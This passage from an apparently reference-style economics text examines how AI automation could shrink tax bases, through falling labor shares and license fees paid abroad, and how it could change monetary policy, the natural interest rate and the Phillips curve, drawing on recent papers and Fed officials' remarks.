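The 15 percent is a rough estimate. The tax rate is around 10 percent on new investments that earn only the normal return, partly because companies can deduct much of the cost of equipment. It is about 28 percent on rents and profits from existing assets, once corporate and capital gains taxes are combined. Dynan and colleagues assume half of AI's capital income falls into each group, which gives an average of 19 percent, and then subtract 4 points for evasion.

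If nearly all of the gains were rents, the tax rate before evasion would be slightly higher than the 25.9 percent average for the richest fifth, so the shift to capital would cost the government very little. The share of the AI companies' income that is rent is therefore worth estimating, because it could affect federal debt more than another few tenths of a point of growth would.

The revenue loss also depends on whose wages disappear. A low-paid clerk may pay a lower federal income tax rate than the owner of the software that replaces her, though her payroll taxes would still be lost. Replacing a highly paid programmer or lawyer costs the treasury much more. AI has so far been better at office work than at cleaning hotel rooms, so estimates based on the average tax rate on all labor may understate the loss.

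The scenario also leaves out the likely cost of expanding public health coverage. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer, so large job losses would increase pressure for public coverage. Dynan and colleagues also don't estimate how much the economy could suffer from too little demand if the people who gain save much of their income.

### When revenue would fall in dollars

ITIF measures revenue in dollars and finds that the labor share would have to drop five points in a single year, from 57 to about 52 percent, before revenue fell. Its model starts with revenue of $4.7 trillion, which a year of growth raises to $4.9 trillion if the labor share stays the same. The model then subtracts 17 cents for every dollar of labor income lost.

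Revenue is about 17 percent of GDP, and the model also taxes labor income at 17 percent, so a one-point drop in the labor share cancels the revenue gain from about one percent of GDP growth. The model's economy grows by roughly 4.5 percent a year (calculated for this reference), which explains the five-point threshold. Revenue would stay below its starting level only if the labor share kept falling, to about 47 percent after two years and 21 percent after ten.

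ITIF is right that this is very unlikely soon. The labor share's recent decline to a record low was only about 0.9 points in a year. The model is conservative in one respect, because it adds no tax on the profits that replace the lost wages. With such a tax, the labor share would have to fall even further.

But growth of 4.5 percent a year includes inflation, so a government can collect more dollars every year and still buy less. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year after inflation, a first-year drop of about 2 points in the labor share would be enough to reduce real revenue. Over ten years, the labor share would still have to fall dramatically, but to about 39 percent rather than 21 percent (calculated for this reference with ITIF's method).

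The model is also little help in judging whether the government can pay for what it has promised. In the ten-year example, revenue is still 4.7 trillion dollars, but the economy is about 55 percent larger, so revenue has fallen from 17 to 11 percent of GDP (also calculated for this reference). That might be enough to service old debt, which doesn't grow with the economy, but it would not cover teachers' pay, health care and new pensions if these keep up with incomes. ITIF's calculation is still compatible with the European and American budget models, which track shares of the economy.

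### When the profits go abroad

The analysis so far assumes that profits stay in the country that lost the wages, which is doubtful for most countries because the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average OECD country under six scenarios. Tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly unchanged to 15 percent lower. If support for displaced workers is subtracted from revenue, the loss reaches 28 percent in the worst case. These figures are illustrations and depend heavily on the assumptions, but they show how much worse the outcome can be than in a model where everyone keeps working and all the owners live in the country.

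Besides profits abroad, Ieong and colleagues point to gains that never become taxable income. If someone asks a free chatbot a question instead of paying an accountant 200 euros to answer it, that person is better off, but the government loses the income tax and value-added tax on the accountant's bill. It gets some revenue back if the person spends the 200 euros on something else.

Bastani and colleagues also consider a case in which foreign investors finance all the additional machines in their benchmark scenario, so that residents own only about 80 percent of the capital. If governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 percent of value added, even if public services stay frozen. The country collects no capital tax on the foreign owners' income, and no consumption tax either, because they spend it elsewhere.

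If governments instead tax capital income where the machines operate, the deficit rises by 0.8 percent of value added when services follow demand and by 0.2 percent when they are frozen. These figures probably better describe a foreign-owned warehouse full of robots that reports its profits locally. The 2.9 percent figure is closer to the result when the income leaves before the local tax office can count it as profit.

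### License fees and dividends

A company can leave a country's profits almost untaxed by charging a fee for its technology. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country whose firms pay a foreign AI owner to use its models. The firms deduct the fee as a business expense, so the money never becomes local profit. A dividend is easier to tax because the local subsidiary normally pays corporate tax before distributing the rest.

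Suppose a European insurer replaces staff who cost 3 million euros a year with a foreign AI service that costs 2 million. At the EU's average rate, the government was collecting about 1.1 million in taxes on the staff. The insurer's profit rises by 1 million, of which the government collects 250,000 euros through a 25 percent corporate tax. The 2 million in fees leaves the country untaxed. Unless the former employees find other jobs, the government loses more than three quarters of the revenue (calculated for this reference).

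| Tax in the customer's country | Income that leaves as a license fee | Income that leaves as a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | Misses it, because the local firm deducts the fee | Reaches it before the firm pays the dividend |
| Tax on robots or computing hardware | Reaches only machines inside the country | Reaches only machines inside the country |
| Digital services tax | Reaches it through sales to local customers | Reaches the sales behind the profit |
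| Withholding tax on payments abroad | Reaches it, within treaty limits | Reaches it, within treaty limits |
| Wealth tax on residents | Misses foreign owners | Misses foreign owners |

Wossnig finds that only a digital services tax and a withholding tax reliably reach the fee. A digital services tax takes a percentage of a company's sales in the country, wherever the company reports its profit. Under a withholding tax, the local customer keeps back part of the payment and sends it to the tax office. In his analysis, token taxes mostly miss the fee. But a token tax designed as a percentage of what local customers pay for tokens would work much like a digital services tax.

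Existing rates are low, so being able to tax the income solves only part of the problem. The United Kingdom's 2 percent digital services tax would collect 40,000 euros from the insurer's fee. Tax treaties commonly cap withholding on license fees and dividends at rates from the low single digits to about 15 percent. Withholding 10 percent of the fee would collect 200,000 euros. Together with the corporate tax, these two taxes would still recover less than half of the 1.1 million (calculated for this reference). Wossnig's simulations use a 10 percent digital tax and a 30 percent withholding rate, which he acknowledges is above typical treaty limits. A country that wanted to withhold that much would have to renegotiate its treaties, probably with the country where the AI companies are based.

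Delay could make the problem harder to fix. In Wossnig's model, the foreign owner's income from AI is about an eighth of the country's output, and foreigners eventually own about 70 percent of its capital. If the AI owner gains more power over prices as automation spreads, its income roughly doubles to a quarter of output and foreign ownership approaches 100 percent. These figures depend on an assumed profit margin, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Competition between AI companies could push the margin down. Local firms and customers would then keep more of the gains, and the government could tax those gains in the ordinary way.

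The United States is in a better position because it can tax the AI companies at home, but it too may have to wait for the revenue. Wossnig noted in June 2026 that the leading AI developers were still losing money and did not expect steady profits until around the end of the decade. A company without profits pays little or no corporate income tax, while the government immediately loses the payroll taxes on any jobs the company replaces.

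## Whether interest rates can still keep people employed

When a company replaces workers with machines, other companies lose some of their customers. Central banks normally respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, but a rate cut may work differently in an economy that pays out less in wages. In Fornaro and Wolf's 2026 model of this problem, the same wave of automation can lead to a slump or a boom, depending on what the central bank does.

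### How automation could cause a slump

Nine tenths of the people in the model are workers, who own nothing and spend everything they earn. The other tenth own all the machines. They value wealth itself as well as consumption, and they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Automation therefore moves income from workers to the owners, who save much of it.

In the 100-dollar economy, workers earn and spend 60 dollars. Capital owners receive the other 40, which equals their own consumption plus investment in machines. Suppose automation raises the capital share from 40 to 43 percent, and the central bank keeps the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, unchanged. Workers still spend exactly what they earn, so capital income still has to equal capital owners' consumption plus investment. If that amount stays at 40 dollars, output has to shrink until 40 dollars is 43 percent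 of it:

new output / old output = old capital share / new capital share = 0.40 / 0.43 = 0.93

Output falls by about 7 percent, and workers' pay falls from 60 to 53 dollars. Employment falls by about 13 percent (calculated for this reference from the model's equations).

Capital owners' consumption depends on the value of their machines, which depends on total capital income. That income stays at 40 dollars because capital receives a larger share of a smaller economy, so capital owners don't spend more. Investment doesn't rise either. Firms want more machines because machines can do more tasks, but firms also expect weaker sales, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

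Each firm still has a reason to automate, because doing so lowers its own costs. But the workers it lays off were mostly other firms' customers. If enough firms automate, even those that cut their costs can end up selling less.

The slump also holds back potential output, which is what the economy would produce at full employment. If the central bank kept everyone employed, the same automation would eventually raise potential output by 10 percent, but this would take about 23 percent more machines. Firms don't buy those machines when sales are weak, so potential output rises by less than 1 percent. For every 100 dollars of output before automation, the economy then produces about 8 dollars less than its existing machines and workers could, and 17 dollars less than it would have without the slump (calculated for this reference). More than half of the 17-dollar loss would not show up in unemployment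 figures.

Fornaro and Wolf don't claim that a slump is the most likely outcome, and they describe their choice of numbers as highly speculative. Their model also exaggerates the problem by strictly dividing workers from owners, since many workers have savings or own shares through a pension fund. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery. If people expected much faster growth, they might spend and invest more right away.

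### How a central bank could create a boom instead

The natural interest rate is the inflation-adjusted rate at which the economy is at full employment. A central bank that follows it can avoid a slump, but the natural rate changes over time.

The natural rate rises at first because firms need many new machines and their investment adds to demand. In the first year, labor's share of income falls by 1.5 points while output barely grows, so total pay drops by about 2 percent. As firms install more machines, output rises by 10 percent and total pay ends up 4.5 percent above its starting level (calculated for this reference), even though labor's share is smaller.

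After the investment boom, the natural rate falls below its starting level because workers' spending makes up a smaller share of demand. The return on machines consistent with full employment falls from 5.5 percent to about 4.7 percent (also calculated for this reference). A central bank would therefore have to raise rates first and cut them later. If firms can expand investment only slowly, the early rise may not happen. Keeping everyone employed also pushes inflation above target in the first few years, which a central bank might not accept.

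The later fall could reach the lower bound, the level near zero below which a central bank cannot usefully cut its rate. Safe bonds pay less than machines, and Fornaro and Wolf set the difference at 5 percentage points. The natural rate on bonds then starts at 0.5 percent and ends at about −0.4 percent. If the central bank cannot cut its rate below zero, output ends up about 2 percent higher instead of 10 percent (calculated for this reference).

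This result depends on the model's simplifying assumption that the real interest rate can't go below zero. In practice, that limit applies to the rate before subtracting inflation. If people expect inflation of 2 percent, a policy rate of zero means a real rate of −2 percent, which is low enough to restore full employment in the example. In the model, the natural rate would fall to −2 percent only if the labor share fell from 60 to about 50 percent (also calculated for this reference). The official US labor share has fallen by roughly that much since 2000, so such a drop is conceivable, but it is far larger than the 3-point drop in the example.

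The lower bound was also a distant concern in late 2026. According to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026), many Federal Reserve officials supported further rate increases in November because inflation had accelerated.

### Whether a lower labor share means lower interest rates

The labor share and the natural rate have fallen together in the United States. *The R*–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by Sophia Cho and New York Fed president John Williams, compares the two from 1970 to 2025. While the labor share fell after 2000, the estimated natural rate dropped from between 2.5 and 4 percent to about 1 percent. A one-point lower natural rate goes with a labor share about 2.5 points lower. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, the corresponding figure is about 3.5 points (calculated for this reference), so the size of the effect is at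 least plausible.

But the data don't show that a falling labor share lowers the natural rate. In Cho and Williams's statistical model, the natural rate affects the labor share, not the reverse, and they warn that something else could be moving both. One possible cause is longer lives. People who expect a long retirement save more, which lowers the natural rate, and some theories also link longer lives to a lower labor share. Under the same theories, faster productivity growth would raise both the natural rate and the labor share, so the natural rate could rise if AI mainly speeds up growth.

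Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, concludes that AI could raise or lower the natural rate of interest overall. Faster growth raises the rate because people who expect higher incomes want to spend some of the money now, and firms want to invest. A one-time improvement in productivity would do this only temporarily, but a lasting increase in the pace of discovery would keep the rate higher. However, workers who fear for their jobs may save more, much of the extra income may go to households that already save a lot, and dominant firms may invest less, all of which would push the rate down.

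A central bank has to set its rate before it knows which of these effects is stronger. An unnoticed rise in the natural rate makes its policy too loose, while an unnoticed fall makes it too tight and reduces employment.

The Fed faced this uncertainty in the late 1990s, when information technology raised US productivity growth by roughly one percentage point for about a decade. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, resisted calls to raise rates aggressively. Lenzu thinks he was right, because unemployment fell below what economists considered sustainable without causing lasting inflation. But nobody could tell at the time how long the productivity gains would last, and technology shares crashed in 2000.

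### A smaller loop between wages and spending

In the model by Kaplan and colleagues, about half of the rise in household consumption after a rate cut came from higher wages. Automation shrinks this loop between wages and spending. Suppose a rate cut leads a firm to spend one more dollar, capital owners' spending is fixed, and workers spend everything they earn. At a labor share of 60 percent, workers receive 60 cents of the dollar and spend it. They then earn 36 cents of those 60 cents, and so on:

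1 + 0.60 + 0.36 + ... = 1 / J = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5

J is again the capital share. The table, calculated for this reference, shows how the total shrinks as J rises.

| Capital share (J) | Labor share | Extra output from one dollar of extra spending |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | $2.50 |
| 60% | 40% | $1.67 |
| 80% | 20% | $1.25 |
| 90% | 10% | $1.11 |

Real economies have a weaker loop than this at any labor share, because workers also pay taxes, save and buy imports. A weaker loop also limits the damage when spending falls. If nervous households cut their spending by a dollar, output falls by $1.11 instead of $2.50.

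A stimulus that adds less output can still add as many jobs. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, all machines are always in use, so firms can meet additional demand in the short run only by hiring. Producing 1 percent more takes about 1.7 percent more workers if people do 60 percent of the tasks, and about 10 percent more if they do only 10 percent (calculated for this report). When people do few of the tasks, a weak stimulus could therefore create many jobs, but a small shortfall in demand could also put many people out of work.

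That result probably doesn't fit AI well. A company with spare computing capacity can serve more customers by running its systems for longer, and may need hardly any extra staff.

### Why borrowing costs could matter more

An economy that depends heavily on machines also has more machines to finance, so the direct effect of a rate cut could grow. In the same model, the value of the machines that firms want to own is

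K = J × Y / (r + δ)

Y is output, r is the real interest rate and δ is the yearly rate of depreciation. The sum r + δ is the annual cost of owning one dollar's worth of machines. The model sets r at 5.5 percent and δ at 15 percent.

In an economy with output worth 100 dollars, firms want machines worth 195 dollars if the capital share is 40 percent, and 439 dollars if it is 90 percent. Cutting the interest rate by one percentage point raises either amount by about 5 percent, which is 10 dollars in the first case and 22.50 dollars in the second. If firms make a tenth of this additional investment in a year, they invest an extra 1 dollar or 2.25 dollars that year.

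| | Capital share 40% | Capital share 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment in the year | $1.00 | $2.25 |
| Extra output after the wage loop | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Part of it that workers receive | $1.50 | $0.25 |

The larger direct effect exactly offsets the smaller loop (calculated for this reference). Rate cuts could therefore still raise output as much in a highly automated economy, but they would do much less for workers' pay. Central banks could easily miss this change because they mostly judge their success by employment and inflation.

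The offset depends on the type of machine. Interest is a smaller part of the cost of equipment that becomes obsolete quickly, such as AI chips. If the depreciation rate (δ) is 30 percent instead of 15, a one-point rate cut reduces the annual cost of owning a machine by 2.8 percent instead of 4.9 percent (also calculated for this reference). If a country imports its chips and servers, much of the additional investment spending would also go abroad.

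AI could also change how households respond to rate cuts. Lenzu suggests that better credit scoring would let more people borrow, so more of them could bring spending forward when rates fall. But people who worry about losing their jobs may refuse to borrow however low rates go. Lenzu also cites evidence that AI credit scoring at Italian banks increased lending in normal times but made lending fall further in crises. Rate cuts would then be least effective in a crisis, when central banks most need them.

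### When cheap credit pays for machines instead of jobs

In Fornaro and Wolf's 2026 model, firms automate every task that machines can do, whatever the interest rate. In their earlier paper, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), firms choose how much to automate. A rate cut makes it cheaper to finance a machine but not to pay a worker, so firms automate more. Fornaro and Wolf find that a cut can raise output this way with little effect on employment or inflation.

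In a revised version of their paper, Fornaro and Wolf find that raising interest rates may reduce automation and productivity, even permanently, while affecting employment only temporarily. A central bank that kept rates high to protect jobs from machines might therefore make the economy less productive without creating lasting employment. Low rates could eventually help workers, because a long period of strong demand can raise their productivity and wages.

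Ferlaino (2026), in *The Dampened Automation Buffer*, argues that some models exaggerate how readily firms switch between machines and people. He simulates a quarter-point rate increase in two versions of the same economy. Output and inflation fall by very similar amounts in both, but employment behaves differently.

In one version, a single household supplies all the labor and owns all the firms. When profits fall, the household feels poorer and accepts lower wages to limit the loss of work. Labor becomes cheap, so firms give many tasks back to people. Employment soon rises above its starting level, even though output is still down.

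The other version separates workers from capital owners. The workers own no shares, so the fall in profits doesn't hurt them and they don't accept such low wages. Firms therefore give fewer tasks back to people. Employment falls less at first, but then stays below its starting level instead of rebounding.

Ferlaino doesn't simulate a rate cut. If its effects mirror those of an increase, a cut would create fewer jobs at first in the version with two groups, but the jobs would last longer because firms would automate less. That would be moderately good news for central banks, though the effect on automation is small, at less than 0.2 percent in either version.

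If machines can do every task, the choice between machines and people matters more, because a worker's pay can't exceed the cost of the machine that could replace her. With 15 percent annual depreciation, lowering the interest rate from 5.5 to 4.5 percent cuts the machine's yearly cost by about 5 percent (calculated for this report). The worker would have to accept about 5 percent less to keep her job, unless a rush of orders pushed up the price of machines. A rate cut intended to protect employment could then reduce it.

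### One interest rate for two kinds of industry

Automation will probably affect some industries much earlier than others, but a central bank has only one policy rate. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, models an economy in which industries that account for 30 percent of spending and jobs adopt AI and the rest do not. In the main version of the model, workers can't move between the two sectors, wages can't fall and prices adjust slowly.

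Everyone has a job at the start, when the interest rate is about 4.2 percent. AI then reduces the need for workers in the industries that adopt it. The central bank can cut its rate to increase total spending, but households still divide their spending between industries in the same proportions. Seventy cents of every extra dollar goes to industries already at full employment, where it raises wages and prices without creating jobs.

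Brault and colleagues compare automation with augmentation, in which AI makes people better at the tasks they already do. The two would raise output equally at full employment. The table shows how far the central bank would have to cut its rate to restore full employment in the industries that adopt AI.

| Assumption | Cut needed after augmentation (points) | Cut needed after automation (points) |
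|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1.48 | 3.34 |
| Workers can move freely between sectors | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Machines can move freely between sectors | 1.06 | 4.09 |
| Prices adjust at once | 0 | 5.99 |

Even augmentation causes some unemployment. When workers become more productive, their employers need to sell more to keep them all busy, but employers lower prices too slowly for sales to grow enough. If prices adjust at once, this unemployment doesn't occur.

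Offsetting automation takes a much larger interest-rate cut because automation removes tasks from workers directly. It also raises the price of using machines, since every firm in the affected industries wants more of them and their total number is fixed. Firms pass some of this cost on to customers, lose sales and need even fewer workers.

In the main version, the interest-rate cut after automation raises total spending by about 3.3 percent. In the 100-dollar economy, 2.30 of the additional 3.30 dollars would go to industries with no unemployed workers. If machines could move between sectors, the required cut would bring the interest rate almost to zero. If prices adjusted at once, the rate would have to be about −1.8 percent, so the lower bound on interest rates could prevent full employment even without a general slump. All these figures were calculated for this reference.

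Assuming a fixed number of machines probably makes automation look worse than it would be. Lenzu reports that capital spending by the largest AI infrastructure companies grew by more than 65 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. If companies can get more machines quickly, the price of using them rises less and firms lose fewer sales. The automation figures are therefore better for showing the direction of the problem than for setting an interest rate.

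In the model, letting workers move between industries reduces the necessary interest-rate cut by more than two thirds. Retraining programs or help with moving could therefore make monetary policy more effective, though a laid-off translator takes much longer to become a nurse in practice than in the model. Letting machines move instead can make matters worse, because they go to the industries that are automating, and the resulting scarcity raises costs in the rest of the economy.

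Brault and colleagues also question whether a central bank should try to save every job. Automation permanently reduces the number of workers an industry needs. If low interest rates keep people employed there, those workers may put off moving to jobs with better prospects. But unemployment is a harsh way to make people change careers, particularly if other industries aren't hiring.

### What Fed officials expect from rate cuts

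In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (February 2026), Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that in an AI productivity boom, the economy could grow strongly while some workers lost their jobs because employers no longer needed their skills. She warned that the Fed might be unable to reduce this unemployment without increasing inflationary pressure. She thought education and workforce policies might be better suited to the problem.

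In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, by contrast, weak spending causes the unemployment, so a rate cut can help. The two kinds of unemployment could occur together. A bookkeeper could lose her job to software, and a waiter could lose his because unemployed bookkeepers had stopped eating out. A rate cut might get the waiter his job back, but it would do less for the bookkeeper.

Cook described a possible path for interest rates close to the one in Fornaro and Wolf's model. She thought that heavy investment in data centers and chips might have raised the natural rate above its pre-pandemic level. The rate could fall again once the productivity gains arrived, or if well-off consumers received a larger share of income. She said it was too early to see the exact changes.

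By September, Cook expected AI to keep pushing prices up in the near term. Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, reports that she expected productivity gains to lower inflation modestly within the next few years. Until then, the investment boom would leave the Fed less room to cut rates to help workers who lost their jobs.

Michael Barr, another Fed governor, urged the country in November to prepare for serious short-term disruption of the job market. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said AI had so far displaced relatively few workers but might already be replacing younger, less experienced ones in some sectors. A central bank can do little to direct new jobs to these workers, because a rate cut affects all employers.

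The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, has been more optimistic, arguing that AI could let the economy grow faster without raising inflation, which might allow the Fed to lower rates. This assumes that supply will grow at least as fast as demand, which the investment boom makes doubtful in the short run. Warsh has also set up a task force on AI, employment and interest rates. EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026) reports that he asked whether the gains would go to workers, to consumers through lower prices, or to capital owners. The answer matters for interest rates because these groups save very different shares of their income.

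In a speech on November 16, Warsh described another way AI could cause unemployment. If the returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices could fall, the economy could slow and more people could lose their jobs, as Rugaber reports. Rate cuts would suit this kind of unemployment better than the kind Cook described, because spending would have fallen while employers still needed people's skills.

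## How automation changes the link between unemployment and inflation

A central bank that cuts interest rates to create jobs has to estimate how much inflation the extra jobs will cause. It does this with the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and slack in the economy, such as unemployment. When few people are looking for work, employers have to offer higher pay, and they pass part of the cost on to customers. A small fall in unemployment raises inflation a lot if the curve is steep and hardly at all if it is flat.

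When the curve is flat, the central bank can support employment in a recession without causing much inflation. But when inflation is already too high, more people have to lose their jobs to bring it down.

Central banks can use the Phillips curve, the link between unemployment and inflation, only because some wages or prices adjust slowly. Automation replaces workers, whose pay adjusts slowly, with machines, whose rental price may adjust quickly. It also changes how much pay workers can ask for. Most studies of robots suggest that automation makes the curve flatter, but in Fornaro and Wolf's model of AI the curve gets steeper.

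### Robots and inflation in American cities

Basso and Rachedi (2023), in *Robot Adoption and Inflation Dynamics*, compared 384 US metropolitan areas from 2008 to 2018. They estimated robots per worker in each area from the number of robots each industry had installed nationally and the number of people it employed locally. They measured inflation using the prices of local services, excluding rent and utilities.

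A local disaster can raise prices and unemployment at the same time, so simply comparing the two across areas could mislead. Basso and Rachedi therefore used only the changes in an area's unemployment caused by shifts in national demand for the products of its farms, mines and factories. High local wages can also lead firms to buy robots, so they predicted each area's robot use from the robots that the same industries had installed in Europe's five largest economies. They compared areas within the same year to remove the effect of Federal Reserve decisions that applied to all of them.

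In an area with an average number of robots, each additional percentage point of unemployment lowered price inflation by about 0.5 points and wage inflation by nearly 1 point the following year. An increase of one standard deviation in robots, a typical difference between areas, made price inflation 17 percent less responsive to unemployment and wage inflation 9 percent less responsive. If these local estimates held for the whole country, lowering price inflation by one point would take about 2 more points of unemployment with average robot use and 2.4 with the additional robots (calculated for this reference).

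The estimates are imprecise. The 17 percent could plausibly be between 2 and 32 percent, and the 9 percent between near zero and 18 percent (also calculated for this reference from the published standard errors). The data therefore support some flattening. Basso and Rachedi also infer from the gap between the two figures that prices react less to wages, but the data don't show this reliably.

Their main explanation is that robots limit how much pay workers can demand. Suppose a warehouse pays workers 20 dollars an hour and a robot that does the same work costs 22. When workers become scarce, they can demand more than 20, but if they demand more than 22, the warehouse will buy the robot. Pay therefore rises less when unemployment falls, even if the warehouse never buys a robot. Firms that already use robots also have a smaller wage bill, so a pay rise adds less to their prices.

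Basso and Rachedi built a model with both effects and tripled the number of robots, starting from 2 per 1,000 employees. Prices became 14 percent less responsive and wages 13 percent, so the model comes close on prices but overstates the effect on wages. In the 2025 version of their paper, they add that robots weaken the link between unemployment and inflation more in highly unionized areas. This supports the bargaining explanation, because union members have more bargaining power to lose.

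The threat works only if the employer can get the robot. In a large boom, many firms want robots at once and manufacturers can't make them fast enough, so the robot in the example might cost 30 dollars an hour. Workers can then ask for higher wages, and the curve becomes steep again. Basso and Rachedi think this could help explain why the curve seemed to steepen after the pandemic.

AI companies can start more copies of a program much faster than a factory can build robots, so the threat to automate might remain credible in a larger boom, at least until the data centers are full. However, Thaler, an economist at the European Central Bank, questioned the model's assumption that sellers of automation have no market power (2024). A dominant AI company could raise its price whenever labor became expensive, which would give workers back some of their bargaining power.

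### The loss of routine jobs in the euro area

Automation can also flatten the Phillips curve by changing which jobs are left. *Job Polarisation, Labour Market Fluidity and the Flattening of the Phillips Curve* (Siena and Zago, 2024) studies 11 early members of the euro area from 2002 to 2018. Before 2009, unemployment was weakly related to changes in core inflation, which leaves out volatile prices such as energy. Afterward, the relation practically disappeared.

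Over the same years, the share of people in routine jobs (clerical, craft and plant work) declined. It fell at a similar pace across countries in normal times, but recessions sped up the decline by very different amounts. Using these differences, Siena and Zago found that countries whose mix of jobs changed more in a recession had a flatter Phillips curve afterward. The shifts during the Great Recession and the European debt crisis explain more than a fourth of the flattening.

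One explanation for the weaker link between unemployment and inflation is that people in nonroutine jobs, such as sales, services and management, change employers more often and are more likely to have temporary contracts. Employers who can easily hire and dismiss people respond to a busy period by hiring, so they have less need to raise pay. Wages and prices then react less to unemployment.

This mechanism may not apply to AI, which can also do much of the professional work that expanded as routine jobs disappeared. If AI eliminates the jobs in which people change employers most often, the Phillips curve could even become steeper again.

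### How much of the flattening comes from automation

Automation is probably a minor cause of the flatter Phillips curve in the United States. According to Thaler's summary of Basso and Rachedi's results, automation flattened the curve by 9 percent over 50 years, about an eighth of the 68 percent total found in earlier research (fraction calculated for this report). Siena and Zago attribute a larger share of the flattening to the loss of routine jobs, but imports and offshoring also eliminate those jobs, so automation can't account for all of that share.

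The leading alternative explanation is trust in central banks. If people expect inflation to stay near 2 percent, they don't ask for much bigger raises when unemployment falls. The curve may also have flattened less than most economists think. Siena and Zago cite work by Hazell and coauthors which found that the American curve was already quite flat in the early 1980s.

International evidence on robots is mixed too. In *Inflation Dynamics in the Age of Robots*, Fueki and Maehashi conclude from a panel of countries that robots are one reason inflation responds so little to economic activity. *Robots and Labour* (2020) covers 26 industries in 33 countries and finds that more robots didn't significantly raise wages, and so should not have affected inflation much. But average wages could stay the same while becoming less sensitive to unemployment, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

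The surge in inflation after 2020 reopened the question of whether the Phillips curve is flat. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a survey of the research, Benigno and Eggertsson found that the curve becomes steep once job vacancies outnumber unemployed people. Beaudry, Hou and Portier found that a nearly flat curve still fits the American data if the calculation includes people's expectations of inflation. According to the survey, unemployment is linked more reliably to wages than to prices.

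### Why the curve could become steeper

Fornaro and Wolf get the opposite result in their 2026 model, where wages are sticky but prices are not. It follows from the equation for the labor share. With W for the wage in dollars and P for the price level, the wage after inflation is W / P, so

W × L / P = (1 − J) × Y

J is again the capital share, L is labor and Y is output. Solving for the price level gives

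P = W × L / ((1 − J) × Y)

Now hold the wage and the number of machines fixed. One percent more labor then raises output by only 1 − J percent, because the additional workers share the same machines. Labor therefore grows faster than output, and the price level rises:

P / P* = (Y / Y*)^(J / (1 − J))

Y* is potential output, and P* is the price level when output is at potential. Fornaro and Wolf write the exponent as 1 / (1 − J), but this appears to be a mistake that counts the extra labor and leaves out the extra output it produces. Their own equation for the labor share gives J / (1 − J). Both exponents rise with J, so their conclusion that automation steepens the curve still holds.

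The table, calculated for this reference from the corrected formula, shows what a central bank gets in return for a 1 percent rise in prices.

| Capital share (J) | Extra output | Extra employment | Price rise if employment grows by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 0.67% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 0.25% | 1.25% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

When the capital share rises from 40 to 90 percent, the extra output falls by more than nine tenths, but the extra employment falls by only a little over half. A central bank could still create jobs, but the additional workers would produce very little.

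Prices rise even though wages don't, because the number of machines is fixed and their rental price can rise immediately when demand for them increases. If firms could rent more machines at the same inflation-adjusted cost, prices in this model would not rise at all while wages stayed fixed, whatever the capital share (derived for this reference). AI would then make the curve steep only when data centers have no spare capacity.

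### How both results can be true

In Basso and Rachedi's study of how wages and prices respond to unemployment, automation makes wages respond less. Fornaro and Wolf hold the response of wages fixed and study how the cost of production rises with output. Their equation can include both effects. If a 1 percent increase in employment raises wages by some percentage, prices rise by that percentage plus J.

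In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, wages rise by 0.5 percent in a year when employment is 1 percent above its full-employment level, so prices rise by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 percent. Suppose automation raises J from 0.4 to 0.43 and also makes wages 9 percent less responsive, as in the American cities. Prices then rise by 0.455 + 0.43 = 0.885 percent, so the curve is slightly flatter.

Below full employment, simulated wages respond much less, by only 0.1 percent. The same changes then raise the price response from 0.5 to 0.521 percent, making the curve slightly steeper (all figures calculated for this reference). This combination of numbers is arbitrary, but it shows that weaker bargaining matters most where pay was already responsive. The cost of machines matters more as the capital share approaches 100 percent.

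Thaler similarly distinguishes two Phillips curves. In the data, the curve relating inflation to firms' costs is steep, while the curve relating inflation to unemployment is flat. Automation could flatten the unemployment curve without changing the cost curve, though he asked Basso and Rachedi for evidence of this.

Automation could make unemployment a misleading guide to inflation. Suppose AI puts many office workers out of work while data centers run at full capacity. A central bank that looked only at unemployment would conclude that the economy could produce much more, but extra spending would mainly raise the price of computing. The bank would also need to watch spare machine capacity and firms' costs.

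### Monetary policy when hardly anyone earns a wage

If sticky wages were the only reason monetary policy worked, it would lose nearly all its influence over output in a fully automated economy. At a capital share of 99 percent, a 1 percent rise in prices would come with only 0.01 percent more output (calculated for this report).

But many prices are sticky too. A company that sells computing power on annual contracts can't raise the price when customers order more after a rate cut. If it has idle machines, it runs them, and output rises without any hiring. The effect would last until the contracts came up for renewal.

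*Automation and Nominal Rigidities* (Fueki, Katsuki and colleagues, 2023) models an economy in which both wages and prices can be sticky. When a rate cut raises wages, firms give more tasks to machines. This adds to output and holds down costs, so inflation rises less and the Phillips curve flattens. The effect is largest when prices are sticky and wages are flexible, so monetary policy in this model doesn't need sticky wages to affect output.

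The additional boost from automation requires tasks that firms can still hand over to machines. Once those tasks run out, the curve becomes steeper. In a fully automated economy, only the ordinary effect of sticky prices would remain. Ferlaino's results, described earlier, suggest that such models exaggerate how readily firms switch between machines and people.

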